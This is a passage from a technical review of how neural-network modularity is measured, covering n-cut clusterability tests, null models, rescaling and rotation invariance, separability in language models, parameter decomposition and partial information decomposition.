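Training might lower the n-cut through repeated small adjustments to the weights, regardless of what the network learns, or the network might become clusterable because it learns something. To separate these explanations, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels from 0 to 9.

With 60,000 such images, the networks could not memorise the labels, and their accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing. Before pruning, their average n-cut was 10.29 without dropout and 10.27 with it, no better than at initialisation. Extending training from 20 passes through the data to 1,000 made no difference. After pruning, the networks without dropout scored 9.34, against 9.33 for their copies, and none of the 20 networks, with or without dropout, beat all its copies. The researchers then reduced the set to 3,000 images and trained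 for longer. All ten networks without dropout memorised every label and beat all their copies, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. With dropout, only some networks memorised the set, and six of ten beat all their copies.

These controls are good evidence that clusterability comes from learning and not from weight adjustments alone. They also weaken the case for treating the groups as meaningful parts. Random labels contain no natural subtasks, such as detecting edges or loops, that separate groups could perform. Yet the gap between the memorising networks and their copies is 0.41, larger than the 0.30 for the comparable digit classifiers. A network can therefore be relatively clusterable even if its task has no parts that correspond to the groups.

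Other experiments used tasks that divide naturally. Filan and colleagues placed two narrow digits side by side in one image. In one version, both digits belonged to the same class, and the network had to name that class. In the other, the digits were independent, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should encourage it to process the two halves separately. After pruning, the networks trained on sums scored better than their shuffled copies by an average of 0.72, compared with 0.11 for those trained on matching digits. With pictures of clothing, the contrast was smaller, 0.41 against 0.35. On that dataset, the networks trained on sums had a worse raw score (8.64 against 8.45, where lower is better), so the expected effect appeared only in the comparison with shuffled copies.

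Training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines did not produce the most clusterable networks. It should have if groups form because different regions of a network process different kinds of input. Without dropout, networks trained on the mixture scored 7.96, between those trained on lines alone (7.36) and digits alone (8.88). Filan and colleagues caution that this result may not generalise because the line pictures are artificial.

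### Choices that change the verdict

The two tests give opposite results for the unpruned L1 networks. Their n-cut of 9.06 is clearly lower than the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained networks, so training made them more clusterable than they were at the start. But their shuffled copies average 6.50, so the trained networks are much less clusterable than a random arrangement of their own weights.

This is probably because L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones, so the score depends on where the large ones are. Suppose a layer has four large weights, all leading out of the same neuron. They connect five neurons, and any division of those five into two groups has an n-cut of at least 1.14. If shuffling scatters the weights so that no two share a neuron, they form four separate pairs, which can be divided with an n-cut of 0. A network that concentrates its strong connections on a few neurons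 would therefore look less clusterable than its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and L1 does not always have this effect. They also trained networks to compute 512 polynomials at once, and after pruning, all five L1 networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, with an average n-cut of 6.67 against 8.47.

Pruning can also reverse the result of a clusterability test. Before pruning, five small convolutional networks trained on digits with L2 regularisation had an average score of 8.05, against 10.25 for their copies (lower means more clusterable), and all five scored lower than every copy. After pruning, the networks averaged 10.75 and the copies 9.76, and none of the five scored lower than every copy. The networks' accuracy was about 99% both before and after pruning.

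The number of groups, k, matters just as much. Filan and colleagues repeated their test on 40 pruned networks with several values of k and a stricter standard of 320 shuffled copies. All 40 networks were more clusterable than every shuffled copy with k = 7, as were 39 with k = 10 and 37 with k = 4, but none were with k = 2. They conjecture that their results hold for any k that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

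The failure at k = 2 may reflect the networks' layered structure rather than the effects of training. These networks have five weight matrices between neighbouring layers. If each matrix had the same total weight, separating the early layers from the late ones at the middle matrix would give an n-cut of 0.4. The observed scores were between 0.31 and 0.33, so the algorithm was probably making a cut close to this one. The score of such a cut depends only on each layer's total weight, which shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change. Every shuffled copy therefore gets the same score as the original, and the test has almost nothing to detect. If so, the networks may still have groups that run lengthwise through the layers, which a search for two groups does not find. Testing only k = 2 would have suggested that training produces no groups.

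Researchers can also vary the null model. Shuffling all the weights in a pruned network moves the zeros too, so the copies lose the pattern of which connections exist. Filan and colleagues therefore made a second set of copies by shuffling only the non-zero weights. These copies were more clusterable than the fully shuffled ones, which suggests that pruning removes connections in a way that promotes clustering. The trained networks they examined were even more clusterable, so the sizes of the remaining weights also contribute.

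Some networks trained with L2 had n-cuts close to zero because small sets of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Before making any comparisons, Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until their scores were well above zero, since they felt that the near-zero scores misrepresented "the true clusterability of the bulk of the network". The decision is defensible, because a few stray neurons are poor evidence about the other thousand. But by the definition of the n-cut, a disconnected set is a perfectly separable part. Filan and colleagues rejected the measure's results based on a prior idea of what a part should look like, and anyone repeating the study without that idea would report different numbers.

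The starting weights also affect how clusterable a trained network is. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then multiplied the weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6 and the weights between same-tagged neurons by 4.6. After ordinary training and pruning, these networks averaged 5.75 on digits, compared with 8.88 for networks with standard starting weights, and were equally accurate. The task evidently does not determine how clusterable a network becomes. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

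### Whether the groups do anything

Low n-cuts show that groups have relatively few connections to each other, but not that the groups have functions. Hod and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tested whether the groups have functions in image classifiers, using 16 groups for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet ones. They split each group by layer into "subclusters", since different layers tend to represent different things. They then compared each subcluster with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

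They ran lesion tests and feature-visualisation tests. In the lesion tests, they disconnected all the units in a subcluster and measured how far overall accuracy fell, which they call importance. They also measured whether accuracy fell much more for some classes of image than for others, as it would if the subcluster specialised in those classes. In the feature-visualisation tests, they optimised an image to excite the whole subcluster as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite every unit, the units probably respond to related features. They also checked whether the network confidently assigned that image to a single class.

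Their main summary is the Fisher statistic. Each subcluster gets a percentile p for its rank among the 20 sets, with low values for the most important or most coherent, and the statistic is the average of −log p. It is about 0.98 for subclusters no different from random sets. The logarithm gives great weight to the best ranks. Suppose four of ten subclusters rank first out of 20 (p = 0.025) and the other six rank last (p = 0.975). Each of the four contributes 3.69 and each of the six contributes 0.03, so the average is 1.49, well above chance, although most of the subclusters are less important than every random set. The statistic detects whether a clustering contains an unusual number of outstanding groups, and it can be high even if the typical group is unremarkable.

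Hod and colleagues used a second summary, the effect measure, to describe the typical subcluster. It averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is a subcluster's result and μ is the mean for its random sets, so 1 means no difference. The two summaries often give conflicting results. For importance, the Fisher statistic was above 0.98 in all 20 combinations of five kinds of network and four clustering methods, ranging from 1.10 to 2.54. But the effect measure was below 1 in 13 of them, meaning that the average subcluster did less damage than a random set. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by their weights, the Fisher statistic was 1.50 and the effect measure was 0.68, or roughly half the damage of a random set. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, both summaries indicated that subclusters did more damage than random sets.

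Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic as a success even when the effect measure is low, because they want to find groups worth closer study. This is reasonable for a screening tool, but a claim that the whole network divides into functional parts needs more evidence, since it concerns typical groups as well as outstanding ones. A group can also be important without being separable. Removing it can be disastrous because it does one essential job, or because every other group depends on it.

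Visualisation scores showed that the groups were reliably more coherent than random sets in the features they responded to. In all 20 combinations, however, lesioning the groups had less class-specific effects than lesioning random sets. The units in a group may detect related visual features that many classes share. Clustering can find an obvious division in a task. In networks trained to add two side-by-side digits, almost all the groups in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, far more clearly than random sets did.

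Hod and colleagues expected that clustering by weights might do worse than clustering by correlated activations, because weights carry no information about what happens when the network runs. They found no clear overall difference. In the visualisation tests on the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the effect measures were higher for the two activation-based methods (1.33 and 1.38) than for the weight-based ones (0.87 and 1.01). This test may favour activation-based groups, because units that tend to respond together are easier to excite with a single image. Even where the scores were similar, the two approaches may have grouped the units differently.

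### Separability in language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) later extended these tests to language models in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They conclude that pretrained models form "highly enmeshed" clusters, which sounds very different from the earlier findings. For one weight matrix at a time, they divide the input and output neurons into k groups. Their score is the share of the total squared weight that connects neurons in the same group. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, two groups scored 0.6, where they expected 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two groups scored 0.60 and four groups scored 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25.

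Their chance level is 1/k, which is correct for random weights only if the groups are the same size. If 80% of the neurons on each side of the matrix belong to one group and 20% to the other, 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the total weight would fall inside groups if the weights were random. A score of 0.6 could therefore be better or worse than chance, depending on the group sizes. Comparing the score with those of shuffled copies would have avoided this problem, because the algorithm could form unequal groups in the copies too.

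The results of Golechha and colleagues conflict with those of Filan and colleagues less than the wording suggests. Both teams found networks in which most of the weight crosses between groups, such as VGG-16 with twelve groups and Pythia-70m with four. Filan and colleagues called such networks clusterable because shuffled copies scored slightly worse, while Golechha and colleagues called them enmeshed because the groups were far from independent. A network can easily fit both descriptions. The two teams' scores are not directly comparable, since one uses absolute weights across a whole network and the other uses squared weights in a single matrix.

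Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be separable by adding a reward for keeping weight inside groups. They assigned neighbouring neurons to four equal blocks without first looking for natural groups. After two passes through a sample of Wikipedia text, Pythia-70m's clusterability score with four groups rose from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly even when every component was completely divided into groups. If a network can adopt an arbitrary division without losing accuracy, the connections between groups in an ordinary network do not prove that its task requires them.

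Separating the weights did not make the groups specialise. In the CIFAR-10 networks, some groups were both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class such as trucks, but so were some groups in ordinary networks. In a Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the reward, and the separated model performed worse. With only one group running in a layer, the separated GPT-2 failed on about 80% of the test items.

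This disappointing result has at least two explanations. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail. In the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments they also separated only certain matrices, so attention and the residual stream could still mix information from all the groups. One benefit of the method was that each CIFAR-10 class needed fewer connections. When they pruned networks down to those connections, ordinary networks kept 61% more parameters on average than separated ones. The connections that the reward discouraged make up less than 0.4% of the network, so their absence alone cannot explain the difference.

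*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, from August 2026, scores each possible link between two attention heads in GPT-2 by how much the directions the earlier head writes to overlap with those the later head reads from. The choice of null model has a large effect on how many links count as significant. When the null model randomly rotates one head's directions, 47% of the possible links are significantly stronger than chance. The paper's map instead compares each link with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, and keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links, or less than 4%.

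The largest connected part of the resulting graph has 133 of the model's 144 heads and 717 linked pairs. The Louvain algorithm divides it into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers, with a Q of 0.283. Nine of ten random seeds give five communities and one gives six. This Q is weak evidence of groups, because chance could account for most of it. By the scaling rule that Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral found, a random graph with this many links per node would have a Q of about 0.25. That estimate is rough, because it ignores link strengths and the fact that heads in the same layer cannot be linked.

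Ablation gives much stronger evidence for one of the communities. Its 30 heads include all five induction heads, which copy earlier text. The test shows GPT-2 a string of random tokens twice and measures how much better it predicts the second copy. Freezing the output of all 30 heads at its average removed 94.7% of that improvement, against a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. Freezing the other 25 together removed 72.9%, although freezing one of them removed only 1.9% and freezing the remaining 24 only 13.5%. The joint effect is far larger than the sum of the separate ones, which suggests that these heads partly compensate for each other. The map therefore includes members of a copying system that a search for individual induction heads would miss.

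Freezing the community also increased GPT-2's prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats per token. Either these heads have other functions, or predicting ordinary text also depends on copying. The result was similar in GPT-2-medium, where the community had 47 heads, but harder to interpret in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community included 443 of 1,024 heads, too many to count as a small, specialised part. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of heads matched by layer removed 97% of the improvement, so the ablation could not distinguish the community from random heads.

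A network can also keep its groups while losing the ability that seemed to depend on them. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts language models. They linked two experts whenever the model chose both for the same token, then found communities by maximising Q. Fine-tuning methods that gently held the model to its original choice of experts preserved these communities and improved its results in mathematics and coding. Forcing the model to keep its original choices preserved the communities at least as well, but performance fell sharply. The communities were therefore a by-product of the gentler training, not the cause of its success.

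## Networks that compute the same function but receive different scores

Changes that preserve the function a network computes can greatly alter its clusterability score. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out a standard by which such a score describes the chosen weights rather than what the network has learned.

### Rescaling a neuron

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative inputs with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. The network therefore computes the same function if a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by c and its outgoing weights are divided by c.

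Suppose the hidden units in the six-unit network are ReLUs, and rescale h1 with c = 10. When both inputs are 1, h1's activation rises from 1.1 to 11, but its weight to y1 falls from 1 to 0.1, so y1 still receives 1.1 from it. The scores do change:

| c | n-cut of the two channels | Q of the two channels | n-cut of {x1, x2, h1} and {h2, y1, y2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
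| 100 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

At c = 100, the division in the last column has the lowest n-cut of all 31 ways to form two groups, although it splits both channels. Dividing the network by channel is already not quite the best option at c = 10. There, y1 is connected equally strongly to h1 and h2, and moving it into the other group lowers the n-cut from 0.29 to 0.28.

Comparing the network with shuffled copies doesn't solve the problem. At c = 1, no arrangement of the weights has a lower n-cut than the original's 0.18, but at c = 100 one shuffled copy reaches 0.05, while the original's lowest n-cut is 0.34. Newer weight-based scores have the same weakness. Soligo and colleagues define a group's isolation as the share of its edge weight that stays inside the group. Averaged over the two channels, isolation falls from 0.83 at c = 1 to 0.54 at c = 100.

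Rescaling can make any ReLU network with two or more hidden layers look almost perfectly divided. In the earlier example of four two-neuron layers with every weight equal to 1, separating the first two layers from the last two gave an n-cut of 0.67. Rescaling the first hidden layer by 10 and the second by 1/10 shrinks the weights between them to 0.01, raises the other weights to 10, and lowers the n-cut to 0.001. In this example, comparing the network with shuffled copies would reveal the effect of rescaling, because the copies get the same score.

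Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such extreme cases, but it doesn't fix the scale of the weights either. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) reviews conservation laws that follow from rescaling. In idealised training with infinitely small steps, the sum of a ReLU neuron's squared incoming weights (including its bias) minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant, so the starting weights determine the balance between them. L2 regularisation instead pushes the two sums towards equality, which gives the smallest penalty for the same function. Networks trained by the same recipe are therefore roughly comparable, but some of the differences between regularisation methods in the last section could be due to scale.

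Rescaling preserves a network's function only for some activation functions. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for others, such as sigmoid and tanh, whereas renumbering neurons works for all activation functions. Rescaling also fails for GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2's neurons.

### Two repairs

When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be more clusterable by penalising certain eigenvalues of the weight graph, they noticed that training could reduce the penalty just by rescaling neurons, which would not make a network more modular "in any real sense". So after every training step, they rescaled each hidden neuron until the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2. Their reason for choosing 2 was unrelated to modularity: they wanted to preserve the benefits of He initialisation, a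 standard way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks. He initialisation gives each of a neuron's n incoming weights a variance of 2/n, so their squares sum to about 2.

Filan and colleagues describe this normalisation step only for the networks trained with the penalty. Their weight graph corrects for batch normalisation but not for the scale of individual neurons, so the scores they report for ordinary networks apparently use weights that were not rescaled in this way. After pruning, networks trained with the penalty had an average n-cut of 5.51, against 7.11 for those trained without it. Unless the researchers also normalised the second set, part of that gap could come from the normalisation step rather than from the penalty.

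Fixing the norm of the incoming weights removes the freedom to rescale, so the channels in the six-unit network have an n-cut of 0.18 for every c. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) also normalises parameters before comparing two networks. The normalised score is well defined, but it depends on which norm is fixed, and the network does not determine that choice. An analyst could just as well fix the norm of the outgoing weights, which can give different groups. Suppose h1's outgoing weights are 100 and 10 instead of 1 and 0.1. With incoming norms of √2, the best division separates {x2, h2} from everything else, which puts y2 with h1. With outgoing norms of √2, it separates {h2, y2}, which puts x2 with h1. Both divisions have an n-cut of 0.28, and neither depends on c.

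Another fix is to score paths instead of single weights. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines a path as a chain of neurons in which each feeds the next. No rescaling changes the product of the weights along a path from input to output, because one weight is multiplied by c and another is divided by it. The six-unit network has eight such paths, whose products sum to 2.42. The two paths that stay inside a channel contribute 2 of that, or 83%, for every value of c.

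Path products also correct for some changes that normalisation does not. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes adding "nuisance" neurons, whose incoming weights are arbitrary and whose outgoing weights are zero. Giving the six-unit network one such neuron, with a weight of 10 from each input, raises the channels' n-cut from 0.18 to 1.02. The best division now puts the two inputs and the nuisance neuron in one group. Every path through that neuron has a product of zero, so the neuron doesn't affect a path-based score.

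A path can involve many units, so n-cut and Q no longer apply directly. There are also too many paths to list easily, about 3 × 10¹³ before pruning in the digit classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Weighting each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all path products through it avoids both problems and takes only a few matrix multiplications. In the six-unit network, this again gives the channels an n-cut of 0.18 at every c. However, the sum still counts paths that cancel out. If two identical hidden neurons have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, they cancel out on every input, so deleting both would change the score but not the function.

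Rescaling can also change some scores based on activations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that it can produce any ranking of ReLU neurons by activation variance. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights gives a ranking that rescaling cannot change. Rescaling also doesn't affect correlations between neurons, which Hod and colleagues used for one of their graphs.

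### Rotating the axes

Rotating activation space, unlike rescaling, replaces the units with mixtures of each other. In a ReLU layer, this normally changes the network's function, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But an analyst can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the function if they also adjust the weights that write to it and read from it.

Rotating a network's hidden axes can greatly change its n-cut. For example, if a small linear network passes two inputs unchanged through two hidden units to two outputs, it consists of two disconnected chains, and dividing it into those chains gives an n-cut of 0. Rotating the hidden axes by 45 degrees and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the outputs unchanged but gives all eight weights a magnitude of 0.71. The n-cut of the original division is then 1, which is no better than chance.

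A null model can make a score depend on the choice of axes even when the raw measurement does not. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) studied a method for counting how many independent directions a language model uses to represent a text. The method compares the variation along each main direction with the variation in shuffled data, made by randomly reordering the values on each axis. Rotating the axes does not affect the variation in the real data, but it changes the variation in the shuffled data. In a controlled test, rotation changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts. Repeating the shuffles with new random seeds, without rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions that relied on the method. The paper also proved that no shuffling procedure of this general kind can keep the values on each axis, remove the correlations between axes and still treat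 all rotations alike. Measures unaffected by rotation separated useful texts from useless ones about as well as this method did.

### The Local Interaction Basis

One response is to derive the axes from the network's own computation. Neurons often respond to several unrelated features. This may be due to superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. A simpler possibility is that the layer has no more features than neurons, but the features lie along directions that don't match individual neurons. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this simpler assumption.

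They first find the main directions in which each layer's activations vary, discard those with almost no variation and rescale the rest to equal variance. Then, working backwards from the output, they calculate how a small change along each direction would affect the next layer on every data point. They rotate the axes to line up with the strongest effects and discard directions with no effect. The remaining directions become the nodes of a graph, whose edges measure how much each direction influences those in the next layer. The companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), shows that a closely related version of this method finds the same directions after any invertible linear change of a layer's activations, apart from reflections and ties. The 45-degree rotation would therefore make no difference.

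A drawback of this invariance is that all linear networks look perfectly separable, whatever they compute, because the method matches each direction with a single direction in the next layer. The building in Simon's example looked separable in the same way once it was described by differences between temperatures instead of the temperatures themselves.

The method worked fairly well on small networks. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues trained five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The interactions were sparser than with ordinary principal components in every layer of every network, and 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The networks distinguished animals from vehicles almost entirely through one direction per layer. Setting the value along that direction to the average for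 the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the networks use it to separate the two categories.

The researchers also used the Leiden algorithm, a refinement of Louvain that also maximises Q, to look for parts in five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. These networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so the natural parts are groups of directions that handle the same frequency. In the best example, which the researchers selected by hand and for which they tuned the resolution setting, the groups it found mostly matched the frequencies. The match was less clear in the other networks, and the researchers concluded that the search was unreliable.

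The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. Removing 80 to 95% of the interactions raised the prediction loss by less than 0.1, though ordinary principal components did about as well. The researchers found no evidence of modules.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suspect that their starting assumption was wrong and that language models do represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In a discussion of the work, a reader suggested another cause, that the method misses real connections because attention can saturate, so that small changes have no effect. The reply was that measuring effects along the whole range from a baseline to the actual activation had given similar results. Superposition remains the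 likelier explanation, but these experiments did not test it. They found no evident modules among these directions in GPT-2, but this falls well short of showing that there are none.

### Measuring what one part tells another

A 2022 proposal was to measure the information that parts of a network exchange instead of the size of their weights. Large weights can lead into a neuron that never activates, and a score designed for one architecture may not work for another. Measuring information seems to avoid both problems. Rescaling a neuron also leaves the information unchanged if the bins for the neuron's values scale with them.

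The obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(B; C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c))],

where the sum runs over all values b of B and c of C. It fails because neurons can share information without exchanging any. Suppose an input A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B and C each copy A directly. They share 1 bit, although nothing passes between them. If C copies B instead, they still share 1 bit. Subtracting what both learn from A does not help. Once A is known, B and C are fixed, so the remaining information is zero in both networks. The same is true of any network whose activations follow from its input with no randomness.

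The proposal therefore relies on intervention. An experimenter runs the network on its usual inputs but sets B to values drawn at random from its normal range, regardless of A, and records how C responds. Writing do(b) for forcing B to the value b, the information that B sends to C is

Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [P(c | do(b)) / P*(c)],

where P*(c) is how often C takes the value c during the intervention. When C copies A directly, forcing B has no effect and the result is 0 bits. When C copies B, the result is 1 bit. The measure separates two networks that look identical to an observer.

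To turn this into a modularity score, the proposal finds the partition whose groups exchange the least information and compares that amount with the average over all partitions. Small groups naturally exchange little, so the score needs a correction for size. Continuous activations have to be binned, and the number of bins affects the result. If C copies B exactly, ten equally likely bins give 3.3 bits, while 100 give 6.6. The experimenter must also decide whether to treat neurons or directions as the parts, and which values to force on B. Unusual values may push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

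The result also depends on when the experimenter averages over inputs. Suppose B copies A, and C is 1 whenever A and B differ. If the experimenter sets B at random and pools all inputs, C is 1 half the time whatever value B has, so the formula gives 0 bits and does not detect B's effect on C. If the experimenter instead applies the formula to each input separately and then averages, the result is 1 bit, because changing B always changes C when the input is fixed.

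### Degeneracy in the loss landscape

Function-preserving changes can also be the thing to measure, instead of a nuisance to remove. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues start from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same result. Such models are called degenerate. The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Then

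λ = lim ε→0 of ε × d log V(ε)/dε.

If N_free of a network's N parameters can vary without any effect, and the loss rises quadratically with the rest, λ is (N − N_free)/2. Doubling λ therefore gives an effective number of parameters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes λ as invariant to reparametrisation, a property that n-cut and Q lack.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues adapt the idea by replacing the training loss with the squared difference between the outputs of the original and altered networks, so that only settings with the same behaviour count. They also measure λ at a small but non-zero ε, because a trained network contains noise that is not worth explaining. They identify three sources of degeneracy: linearly dependent activations in a layer, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLUs that switch on for the same inputs. Rescaling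 a single neuron is the simplest case of the third.

Degeneracies are linked to modularity because they add up across separate modules. If two modules never interact, changing the parameters of one cannot interfere with the other's free changes. If the first module sends a signal to the second, only changes that preserve the signal are sure to remain free. Singular learning theory implies that training favours degenerate solutions, so, other things being equal, it should favour modular ones. The argument has an acknowledged gap, since it holds the connections between modules fixed, and varying them might give non-modular networks just as much freedom. Non-modular solutions could also be far more numerous.

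The argument leads to a new score for a partition, the sum of log(w/√ε) over the links between modules, where w is a link's strength and any link weaker than √ε counts as zero. With ε = 0.0001, one link of strength 1 counts as much as two links of strength 0.1, and with ε = 0.000001, as much as 1.5 of them. In the crossing weight of an n-cut, it counts as much as ten. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest setting it according to the question, for instance by how much networks trained from different random seeds differ. The experiments on the Local Interaction Basis instead maximised Q on the logarithms of the edges, so Q's problems with resolution and near-ties remained.

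### Decomposing the weights themselves

Later work also looks for harmless changes, but one input at a time. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which cites research on degeneracy as its direct inspiration, searches for pieces of a network's weights that an analyst can remove on some inputs without affecting the output. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) relies on a similar expectation, that a network has extra degeneracies on any subset of its data. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes a different line of research, which groups a network's components by how they respond to small changes in the data distribution.

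*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method does not share the assumption that may have made the Local Interaction Basis fail. The pieces are trained so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed on any input, and the rest can be removed in any combination.

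The result was 9,972 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. In attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, so a graph with heads as its nodes would have split them up. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can have separable parts even if it looks integrated when divided into its built-in units.

How separable the model's pieces are depends on the test. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. Keeping only the pieces the method marked as necessary gave losses between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had already reached losses in that range after 8 to 12% of its training. The researchers then used an optimiser to find the most damaging combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. After 20 optimisation steps, the outputs differed from the original's by 0.83 on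 a standard measure of divergence, and after 320 steps they differed by 40.2. The researchers do not think complete robustness is desirable, because a short description has to leave out weak effects that matter only in extremely rare combinations. An analyst therefore has to decide how severe the test should be.

The method also assumes that the network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, which is part of what a measure of decomposability should establish. The researchers were not confident that their definition of a simple piece was the best one, and they did not carefully tune the setting that controls how pieces combine into larger components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) develops a variant that ties the pieces more closely to activations.

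## Synergy and the competing ways to define it

A score based on connection strengths can miss what units do jointly. Suppose a later neuron is active when exactly one of two earlier neurons is active. If the earlier neurons' four combined states are equally common, neither neuron alone provides any information about the later one, but together they determine its state. Researchers call this *synergy*, meaning information about a target that is available only from several sources together. A network that relied heavily on synergy would seem to be integrated, because anyone studying its units one at a time would miss most of the information they carry. But researchers don't agree on how to define synergy, and under some definitions even systems whose parts are unrelated have it.

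### Three equations and four unknowns

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable Y, it is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

so a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits and a constant has none. The mutual information from the last section can also be written in terms of entropy, as I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. The formula still works if X is itself a pair of sources, in which case the result is I(X₁, X₂; Y).

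Mutual information alone does not show how two sources share out what they reveal. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both, and the information is synergistic. If both contain the plain message, the information is redundant. A simple subtraction tells these two cases apart:

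C = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y).

C is positive for the duplicate letters and negative for the encrypted letter. But C is 0 both for a system with one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy and for a system with neither.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate the two. Their *partial information decomposition* (PID) splits the joint information into four amounts, called atoms. Redundancy (Red) is available from either source, each source has its own unique information (Un₁ and Un₂), and synergy (Syn) requires both. The atoms must satisfy

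I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁,
I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂,
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

This leaves "three equations and four unknowns" (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). The data determine the left-hand sides of the equations, but the theorist has to define one of the atoms before any of them has a value. Most theorists define redundancy, and their definition is called a *redundancy function*.

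The equations imply that Syn = Red − C. All redundancy functions therefore give the same difference between synergy and redundancy, and differ only in the level of both. A function that gives 0.1 bits more redundancy also gives 0.1 bits more synergy, and 0.1 bits less unique information to each source. If no atom may be negative, redundancy must be at least the larger of 0 and C, and at most the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

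### Three ways to fill the gap

Williams and Beer's own redundancy function, I_min, considers each outcome of the target separately. The information that source Xᵢ gives about the particular outcome y is

I(Xᵢ; Y = y) = Σ P(xᵢ | y) log₂ [P(y | xᵢ) / P(y)],

where the sum runs over the values xᵢ of the source. I_min takes whichever source gives less about that outcome, then averages over outcomes:

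I_min = Σ P(y) × min{I(X₁; Y = y), I(X₂; Y = y)}.

Minimum mutual information (MMI), which Adam Barrett introduced for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, reverses the order. It averages first and then takes the smaller total, so Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}.

Bertschinger and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from unique information instead. If X₁ has unique information, they argue, there must be some decision in which it is useful, so that a person who sees X₁ can earn a higher reward than a person who sees only X₂. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes the same idea as a game in which Alice, who sees X₁, must prove that she has information the other source lacks. Whether she can do so depends on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. This leads to the definition

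Un₁ = min I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂),

where I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂) is the information that X₁ adds once X₂ is known, and Q ranges over every joint distribution that keeps the real relationship between X₁ and Y and between X₂ and Y. The measure is usually called BROJA, after its inventors' initials.

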